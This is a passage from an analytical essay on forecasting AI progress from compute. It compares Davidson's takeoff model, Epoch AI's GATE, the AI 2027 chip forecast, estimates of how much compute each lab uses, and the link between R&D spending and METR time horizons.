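The loop also means that, counterintuitively, a wider gap brings full automation *earlier* if the requirement for full automation stays the same, because useful but limited AI arrives sooner and speeds up everything after it. Part of this effect arises because the code also uses the width of the gap to set the requirements for the easiest tasks. If a user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though the user has learned nothing new about the easy tasks.

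### One research pool

The Full Takeoff Model has a single level of software, A, for the whole world. A better training method raises A no matter who discovers it, and the developer of the largest run gets the full benefit immediately. The number of labs does not appear in the equations.

Davidson's model accounts for duplicated effort only through the exponent λ, which he calls the parallelization penalty. He attributes the penalty partly to repeated work and partly to work that is hard to divide. Because of it, ten researchers achieve more in ten years than 100 do in one. If λ were 0.5, the ten would achieve about three times as much, leaving aside that ideas get harder to find.

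The penalty is the same whether the 100 researchers work in one lab and share everything or in ten labs that share nothing, so one number covers two different problems. Even a single lab would struggle to divide a problem among 100 people, and changing the structure of the industry would not help. Rival labs also duplicate each other's work, but how much they do so depends on how much they publish, which can change within a few years. The distinction matters because Davidson ranks the penalty third among the parameters that most affect takeoff speed, after the training requirement and the size of the gap.

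### GATE

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, goes further and puts the whole world economy under one decision-maker. This "social planner", a standard device in economics, maximizes the long-run value of consumption. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available compute between training and running AI. Chips wear out at 30% a year, and expanding the stock quickly costs disproportionately more.

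The equation for the largest run, C_T, is very short:

dC_T/dt = D(t)

D is all the effective compute the world uses for training at time t, and all of it is added to one run that never ends. No compute is set aside for experiments. In the notation of the first section, s and f both equal 1, and the planner chooses r.

These assumptions let the planner expand the largest run quickly. At the start of 2025, the largest run in GATE is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 10^28 FLOP a year are available for running AI. By moving half of that compute to training, the planner could make the largest run 100 times bigger within a year. If ten equal labs shared the world's compute instead, and each put a tenth of its R&D compute into its final run, the largest run would get a hundredth of the compute it gets in GATE for the same r.

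Software research follows the same ideas production function, but with dollars as the input. The default λ is 0.14, the product of two estimates. The first, 0.4, is the return to research labor and comes mainly from the history of the chess program Stockfish. The second, 0.35, accounts for research labor growing less than proportionally with spending. Doubling the world's spending on software research therefore speeds up progress by only 10%. Unlike Davidson, Epoch AI does not let AI do research in this version of the model, so AI helps research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it.

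Epoch AI says in its documentation that GATE's outputs follow from the assumptions the user enters and are not the institute's own forecasts. Epoch considers the broad patterns more reliable than the numbers.

### The world is not one project

The *GATE* paper acknowledges the objection that AI labs compete and nobody coordinates their investments. A lab cannot train on its rivals' chips or use methods they keep secret. If five labs discover the same trick independently, they have all done the same work for a single gain in A. Each lab has only one of the five tricks a planner would have if the labs make different discoveries and publish none of them. Competition may also change how much labs invest and when they release a model. Neither model derives these decisions from the labs' incentives. Davidson assumes how spending will change once investors recognize AI's potential.

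Epoch AI replies that a planner's choices may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. It sees research as one large exception. Others learn from a company's research, so the company captures only part of the benefit and will do less research than a planner would. GATE therefore has an optional "R&D wedge" that makes the planner underestimate the return on research. At its default value of 8, the planner acts as if only an eighth of the money spent on research had any effect.

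The wedge deals with only part of the objection. With a λ of 0.14, progress would at first slow by only about a quarter if software research spending fell to an eighth. Everything the remaining researchers discovered would still go into the common pool, and one run would still get all the training compute. The wedge also assumes that knowledge spreads easily, which secrecy prevents.

A better defense of the single research pool is that both models estimate research productivity from past progress. Many competing labs and universities produced that progress, with some duplicated effort, so the fitted constants already include this waste. Rivalry then changes the forecast only if the share of duplicated effort changes. But much of the record comes from years when AI researchers published most of what they found. If labs now publish less, a model fitted to those years will project too much progress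 for the leading lab.

The same defense does not work for treating compute as one pool, because ideas can spread easily between labs but a chip that one lab is using is not available to its rivals. GATE starts from the size of an actual run, so its initial level is right, but the planner can then enlarge the run with compute that belongs to other companies. Davidson's cap of roughly 10% is a more cautious version of the same assumption.

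### The projected dates

With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model projected that AI would become able to do all cognitive work in about 2040, though the exact year depends on the version. The random simulations in his summary for Open Philanthropy have a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gets from Biological Anchors. His best-guess settings give 2044, or about five years earlier if developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think longer.

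He also estimates that the work AI does before full automation makes his dates about six years earlier than Cotra's, and that faster growth in spending on the largest run makes them about two years earlier. Even a large change in the share of the world's compute that goes into one run therefore moved the date much less than the feedback from automation did.

Forecasters who update the model with later data get a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s; John Crox, for example, got 2030. Training compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson assumed. Following Cotra, Davidson had deliberately chosen a slow rate for algorithms, with A doubling every two and a half years, and he estimated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. The training requirement has a larger effect. When he lowered its median from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date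 moved from 2043 to 2034.

GATE also gives 2034 with its median settings, even though its requirement is higher, at 10^36.5 effective FLOP. One reason is that using more computation to run the AI can replace part of its training. The defaults in the *GATE* paper allow up to 100,000 times more computation at runtime, which is equivalent to making the training run about 300 times larger. That lowers the training run needed for full automation to about 10^34 effective FLOP. Effective compute has to grow about eightfold a year to get there from 5 × 10^25 in nine years, somewhat less than the 10.7-fold annual growth Astral Codex Ten reports for recent years.

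Much of that growth has to come from chips, because GATE by default caps the total gain from better software at a factor of 10,000. The final run would need at least 10^30 actual FLOP, nearly seven times what all the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. A planner who controls every chip can assemble such a run far more easily than a single company can.

Another choice makes GATE's date later. Epoch AI takes the requirement from Cotra, who estimated it for 2020 methods, but starts counting software progress in 2025, so it seems to omit five years of progress. At GATE's initial rate, with algorithms doubling in efficiency every year, those years would have lowered the requirement about 32-fold. At eightfold growth a year, that reduction would make the date a little over a year and a half earlier.

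## The AI 2027 compute forecast: dividing the industry's chips among labs

Davidson's model and GATE let a single project draw on the whole world's chips. In April 2025, Romeo Dean published a compute forecast for AI 2027 that starts from the same world stock but divides it among competing companies. Dean estimates how many chips the industry can make by December 2027, what share of them the leading AI company will use, and how much of that share will go into training runs.

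The AI 2027 compute forecast describes its estimates of chip production and company shares as uncertain but informed, and the split within a company as only a best guess. That split also depends on the scenario, in which AI can replace a company's programmers from March 2027. A reader can't derive the arrival date of transformative AI from the 2027 chip numbers, because some of those numbers already depend on an assumed date.

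### From factories to a world stock

AI 2027 forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Dean gets this rate by multiplying two trends. Each year, a given area of silicon performs 1.35 times as many operations and factories produce 1.65 times as much AI chip area, which together give 2.2-fold growth.

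Strictly, this is the growth rate of annual production, which in his table rises from 5 million H100e in 2024 to 60 million in 2027. But when production grows this fast, each year's new chips outnumber all earlier ones, so the stock soon grows at about the same rate.

Dean based the growth of chip output on the slowest steps in manufacturing, which were advanced packaging, which connects the processor to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected suppliers to double their capacity for both each year, but used a lower growth rate of 1.65 times a year because newer chips are harder to make. The supply of wafers, the silicon discs that hold the processors, was not a limit. AI chips took up at most 3% of the two most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023, and would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if output doubled every year.

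He was right about memory, which was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Dean expects wafers to become the bottleneck after 2027, slowing growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the old rate, the supply of new compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. The main advantage of starting from the industry total is that forecasters can anticipate such a limit, which they cannot do by extrapolating the largest training run.

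### The leading company's share

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, largely from Microsoft and Amazon, AI 2027 estimates the shares of chip owners and chip users separately. The users' shares determine the size of the labs' training runs.

Dean uses OpenAI as an example of the leading company. Its share of the world stock rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Since the stock itself grows 2.25-fold a year, OpenAI's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, from 460,000 H100e to about 20 million over the three years.

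Dean calculates the stock, but he bases the share on an argument. He reasons that fast-growing revenue will let the top labs outbid everyone else, so other users' shares must shrink. In his forecast, the share of companies elsewhere in the United States falls from 23% to 11%, and that of the rest of the world from 18% to 11%. Google increases the portion of its AI compute used to develop advanced AI from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from about 30% to 80%.

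The assumption about Google looks doubtful. According to Epoch AI, Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and Google expected slightly more than half to do so in 2026. Some of this compute runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, but much of it goes to outside companies that rent chips.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a similar figure for the leader. In *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), they estimated that one organization will hold about 25% of the world's compute at the start of 2028. However, Google already *owned* about a quarter at the end of 2025, so the forecasters may have had owners in mind.

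### From the leader's chips to a training run

Dean then divides the leading company's compute by use. The percentages in AI 2027 are:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
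| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

This means that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 and used about 100,000 of them for training, 50,000 to generate training data and 10,000 for experiments. Dean defines experiments narrowly because he counts synthetic data and automated research separately.

The share of compute used for experiments jumps in 2027 because, in the scenario, AI does most of the research work by then, so labor is plentiful and experiments become the bottleneck. Running more AI researchers would achieve little, because they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The share for running them therefore stays at 6%, while chips move from training and serving customers to experiments.

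The forecast names its models Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. These are the inputs for the first three:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Leader's share | Share in training | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10^27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |

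For Agent-1, 9% of 18 million H100e is 1.62 million, and 40% of those, or 648,000, are used for training. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 30% utilization, they perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each result from training the existing model for another 10^28 FLOP.

This calculation assigns all of the company's training compute for the whole period to one model. By Dean's numbers, OpenAI's training compute in 2024 came to about 10^27 FLOP, but its largest pretraining run used only about 3 × 10^26.

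One reason was that the chips were in different places. OpenAI rented from at least three providers and had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s, and Dean thought the connections between its sites were too poor for a larger run. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is about as fast as Dean expected the leading company's total to grow, so the size of a single site need not limit the largest run much more than it did in 2024.

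### Who uses the chips

Dean had little public information about who used the world's chips, but Epoch AI has since made detailed estimates. In May 2026, it estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the chips running at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate for each of the five. The figures for the end of 2024 come from the explorer's documentation.

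| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

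Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of its data centers, which the company disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same mix that Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier. It then divides the power among the chip types, using what each draws inside a server (1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for the newer GB200), and converts the result to H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e.

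The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, because the power figure comes from a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, or 74% of OpenAI's capacity. About half of this probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, possibly because it added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

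Epoch AI had to estimate how Google divides its chips to work out Google DeepMind's share. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Half of those served the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running chips. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

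Meta's figure depends on a similar guess. Its AI lab shares chips with the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses about half of them. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest, because the company has published chip counts for its two main sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million that would be running if installation takes one quarter, and about half of the 12 million if it takes two. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the share is probably still under half.

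### The forecast against the estimates

The forecast of the world's chip stock has held up well. AI 2027 predicted 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. The stock grew faster than Dean expected, but from a lower base. If it tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it was just under 7 million at the end of 2024, compared with Dean's figure of 8.5 million.

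The most recent data also fit Dean's forecast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Roughly 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and if growth continues at this rate, cumulative sales will pass 100 million around October 2027. If installation takes a quarter, 100 million would be running around the end of 2027, almost exactly when Dean predicted.

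That extrapolation could be off by several months. Most of the chip estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth is slowing, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin.

The leading company's compute is also close to the forecast. Dean's inputs for Agent-1 give it 1.6 million H100e, and Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.7 million. The five labs' combined compute quadrupled in a year, from about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while the world stock tripled. Their share of all chips sold rose about 1.4-fold. In Dean's forecast, their share rises from 21% to 65% in three years, or nearly 1.5-fold a year.

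In 2026, compute spending was still rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The scenario had Agent-0 reaching 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and Agent-1 reaching four times that by February 2026, but the largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, judged that compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest run. Its best guess, about which it was very unsure, was that no leading company had made a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The scenario also gives Agent-2, by March 2027, more than ten times the compute that Nesov expects for Anthropic's next large run.

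The error is in how Dean splits compute within the company. He expected serving customers to take only 30% of it, but OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between customers and R&D. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, a much smaller share than Dean assumed. His figure for 2025, an average of 1 million H100e, amounts to about 10^28 FLOP over the year. He assigns 40% of this, or 4 × 10^27 FLOP, to training. If half goes to R&D instead, and a tenth of that to final runs, those runs get 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known run.

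The scenario's accuracy about chips also did not extend to capabilities. The AI Futures Project found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. At that pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, but the project chose to give compute less than that share of the weight. Most of its uncertainty about dates comes from not knowing how capable a system a given amount of compute will produce.

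### How long labs can outgrow the industry

A lab can quadruple its chips every year while the world stock triples only by taking a larger share of the stock. If the lab's compute grows by a factor a each year and the world's by a factor b, its share after t years is

s(t) = s(0) × (a/b)^t

The time it takes to get from one share to another is the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of a/b. In Epoch AI's illustration of two labs that start with 20% of the stock, a/b is 4/3, and they reach 80% in a little under five years. The result is sensitive to both growth rates:

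| Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Time for the share to double | Time from 20% to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.4-fold | 2.25-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The second row combines OpenAI's growth through 2025 with the more recent trend in chip sales, and the third uses Dean's rates. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the running chips at the end of 2025. If both quadrupled their compute in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, they now have almost 12 million H100e. If the 2.5-fold trend has held, about 40 million H100e are running worldwide, and the two labs' share is close to 30%. At these growth rates, their share would reach 80% around the beginning of 2029.

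Other labs want the same chips, so the room for growth will run out sooner. In Dean's forecast, the five American labs together use 65% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. If their combined share kept growing 1.5-fold a year, they would need all of it about a year later. Chinese labs have another 12% in the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover them.

The remaining chips aren't all available either, because cloud companies have committed many of them to other customers for years. The hourly price of renting a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the main reason.

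Once the top labs have most of the stock, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the labs' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to quadruple its output of computing power every year. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually, so spending would have to triple every year. It would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output, to $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. The largest cloud companies' capital spending was already on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

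Epoch AI concludes that growth at this rate can continue only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Without that speedup, growth would slow, but Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop. Even with constant spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, chips would improve, and labs could keep doing research with the compute they had.

### Construction lead times

The supply of chips may also slow because large projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates how long a lab has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

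| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

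Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects one around 2035 because of the longer lead times.

Long lead times don't slow growth by themselves. If investors ordered far enough ahead, each project would take longer, but new capacity could still arrive every year. The argument works only if investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Waiting is plausible when an expansion costs hundreds of billions of dollars and nobody knows how much revenue the resulting models will bring in. But investors might find other evidence, such as benchmarks that predict a model's economic value before anyone deploys it.

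Builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days, when similar projects typically took one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than it estimates, but does not accept that it will disappear.

So far, the labs have grown faster than this argument suggests. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. One reason is that a lab doesn't have to wait for construction if it can rent chips that another company has already installed. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Lead times first limit the growth of the world's stock of chips, and they will limit the top labs more directly once there are few chips left to take over from others.

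The effect on the largest training run would come later still. Epoch AI notes that even if a lab's total compute grew more slowly, the lab could keep expanding its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger fraction of its chips. A forecaster who watched only the largest run would miss the slowdown during that time.

### The longest run worth doing

A lab can also make a run larger by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This can't continue for long, because a lab that starts a very long run commits itself to chips and methods that will be out of date before the run ends.

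A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a lab wants to release a model on a fixed date, D, and has to choose its chips and methods when training starts. A run of length T starts at D − T. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

T × e^(g(D − T))

An earlier start increases the first factor but reduces the second. Their product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves 1.35-fold, which gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year. The best length for a training run is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

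Faster algorithmic progress makes the limit stricter. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as another Epoch AI estimate suggests, the same formula gives only 4.6 months.

If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the compute of the largest run would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. That is close to the 3.4-fold growth Dean expects for the leading company's total compute. A lab could make up for shorter runs by using more chips at once, but it would need to devote a larger share of its compute to the run or hold a larger share of the world's compute.

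The limit makes little difference to Dean's own runs. Agent-0 and Agent-1 each train for about eight months, and Agent-2 for nearly a year. Cutting Agent-2's run to 8.6 months would reduce its training compute from about 1.8 × 10^28 to 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

The calculation assumes that a lab can't change a training run once it has started, which is only partly true. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add new chips partway through. Labs can also train an old model further with new methods. The AI Futures Project thinks, for example, that OpenAI probably made GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by further training GPT-4o's base model, which would make it hard to say when one run ended and the next began.

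### Where a plain sum misleads

The industry total shows how many chips the labs could compete for, but it is a poor measure of the compute that currently advances AI, because most of the chips are used for other purposes. Meta and Google use large numbers of them to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Others are used to run freely downloadable language models, generate images, or support work in biology and robotics. Larger recommender systems may increase Meta's revenue, but they do little to bring transformative AI closer.

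Frontier labs use much of their compute to serve customers. If all five labs split their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, they were using about 3 million H100e for R&D at the end of that year, a little under a fifth of the 16 million running worldwide. OpenAI accounted for about 900,000 of these, or between 5 and 6% of the world total. Counting the world total as research compute would overstate any one lab's research compute almost twentyfold. Rival labs may also have used some of their research compute to repeat one another's work.

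The chips that serve customers still matter to a forecast, because they bring in the revenue that pays for more research. A lab can also move some of them to research. It has less freedom with the chips that Microsoft, Amazon or Google use to run its models for their own customers, since the lab may not control those chips. This is one reason Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's compute for OpenAI models out of OpenAI's total.

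H100e are also a poor unit for measuring the capacity to run AI agents, because a chip that generates text often waits for data from memory. According to Epoch AI, the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Dean anticipated this problem, so AI 2027 uses memory bandwidth instead of operations per second to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run.

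Finally, the sum includes the chips of labs that are behind. Those chips only help the leading lab if it can rent or buy them, which is sometimes possible. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its Colossus sites in mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million were left for its own AI lab after the deal with Anthropic. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, to Google from October. These deals gave two of SpaceX's strongest rivals more compute without changing the world total.

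## Research budgets and a forecast built on them

Labs divide their rented chips between customers and research, and they rarely publish the split. Spending figures for OpenAI and two Chinese companies show roughly how much they put into research and how little of that goes to final training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the OpenAI figures to forecast AI capabilities based on all of a lab's R&D compute, not just its largest run.

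### What labs spend on research

In documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, and that journalists later saw, the company put its 2024 compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the research cost over two years and had therefore spent $2 billion on it in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion of R&D compute. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

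Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced in the year or so up to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. The estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D spending therefore depends mainly on GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI knows only to within a factor of two or three.

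The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the models each company released, allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
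| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu convert a training run's FLOP into dollars by dividing by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 25% utilization, takes 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. They repeat the calculation 50,000 times with utilization and rent drawn at random from plausible ranges.

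The three companies may be more alike than the table suggests. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes research on them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its R&D figure covers only fees to outside compute providers and omits hardware the company owns. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

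These shares measure spending, not FLOP. Idle time in experiments raises the final runs' share of FLOP, but reinforcement learning in the final runs lowers it, because the model has to generate a lot of text, which chips do at low utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in the article but 1 to 10% in its appendix. Even with the higher range, a dollar of pretraining buys more than twice as many FLOP as a dollar of reinforcement learning. As labs put more reinforcement learning into their final runs, those runs' share of FLOP could fall below their share of spending.

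AI 2027 assigns 40% of the leading company's 2024 compute to training runs. That looks very different from these figures, but much of the difference comes from how the categories are defined. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute and classed $3 billion of it, or 44%, as "training", which is close to Dean's figure. The final runs in Epoch AI's figures account for only about a sixth of that $3 billion. The rest presumably paid for trial runs and for models that OpenAI never released. Dean mistakenly treated the whole category as if it went into a single model.

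Later figures give less detail about the split. For example, Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's 2026 spending combines research with serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went to R&D, or how much of that went to final training runs.

### From R&D compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizon as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

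Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the level of algorithms. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_Y = ε (g_C + g_A)

Each g is a growth rate. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. According to the ideas production function in the first section, algorithms in the long run grow at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute, so

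g_Y = ε (g_C + (λ/β) g_E)

If final runs and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, R, they both grow as fast as R does:

g_Y = ε (1 + λ/β) g_R

The horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. The factor that connects them, ε(1 + λ/β), must then have been constant too. If it stays constant, a forecaster doesn't need to know ε, λ or β:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

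Halving the growth rate of R&D compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

In OpenAI's data, the two grew at almost the same rate, so the ratio is close to 1. Separate estimates roughly agree. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models gives an elasticity of 0.454, and with a λ/β of 0.95, the ratio is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89.

The claim that compute caused the growth in horizons depends on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research. The trends alone don't show this, because any other input that grew exponentially over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would also have a constant ratio to the horizon.

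Counting all R&D compute has one clear advantage over counting the largest run. Experiments raise A in this model, so a lab that spends more on them makes progress even if its final runs stay the same size. The simple formula gives the wrong rate in that case, however, because it assumes constant shares. Whitfill and colleagues derive the exact version, in which s_C and s_E are the shares of R&D compute in final runs and experiments:

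g_Y = ε [(1 + λ/β) g_R + (s_E − (λ/β) s_C)(g_C − g_E)]

The last term disappears if final runs and experiments grow at the same rate, or if s_E equals (λ/β)s_C. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible, but with λ/β at 0.95, the second would require final runs to take 51% of R&D compute. Denain and Wu's figures are far lower, and Whitfill and colleagues assume 10% in an appendix. The simple formula is therefore safe to use only when the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate.

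The correction can be large. Suppose a tenth of a lab's R&D compute goes to final training runs and the total grows fourfold a year, but all the growth goes to experiments. Under the simple formula with the estimates above, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles every seven months. With the correction, it grows only 1.9-fold a year and takes a little over a year to double. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when its R&D spending nearly doubled but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

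### The test on Llama and Qwen

The elasticity ε can be constant only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, models that share the same methods should then lie on a straight line, and the lines for different families should be parallel.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines to 30 data points from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on several benchmarks. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own line, but all the lines had to have the same slope. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation within these groups (a partial R² of 0.906).

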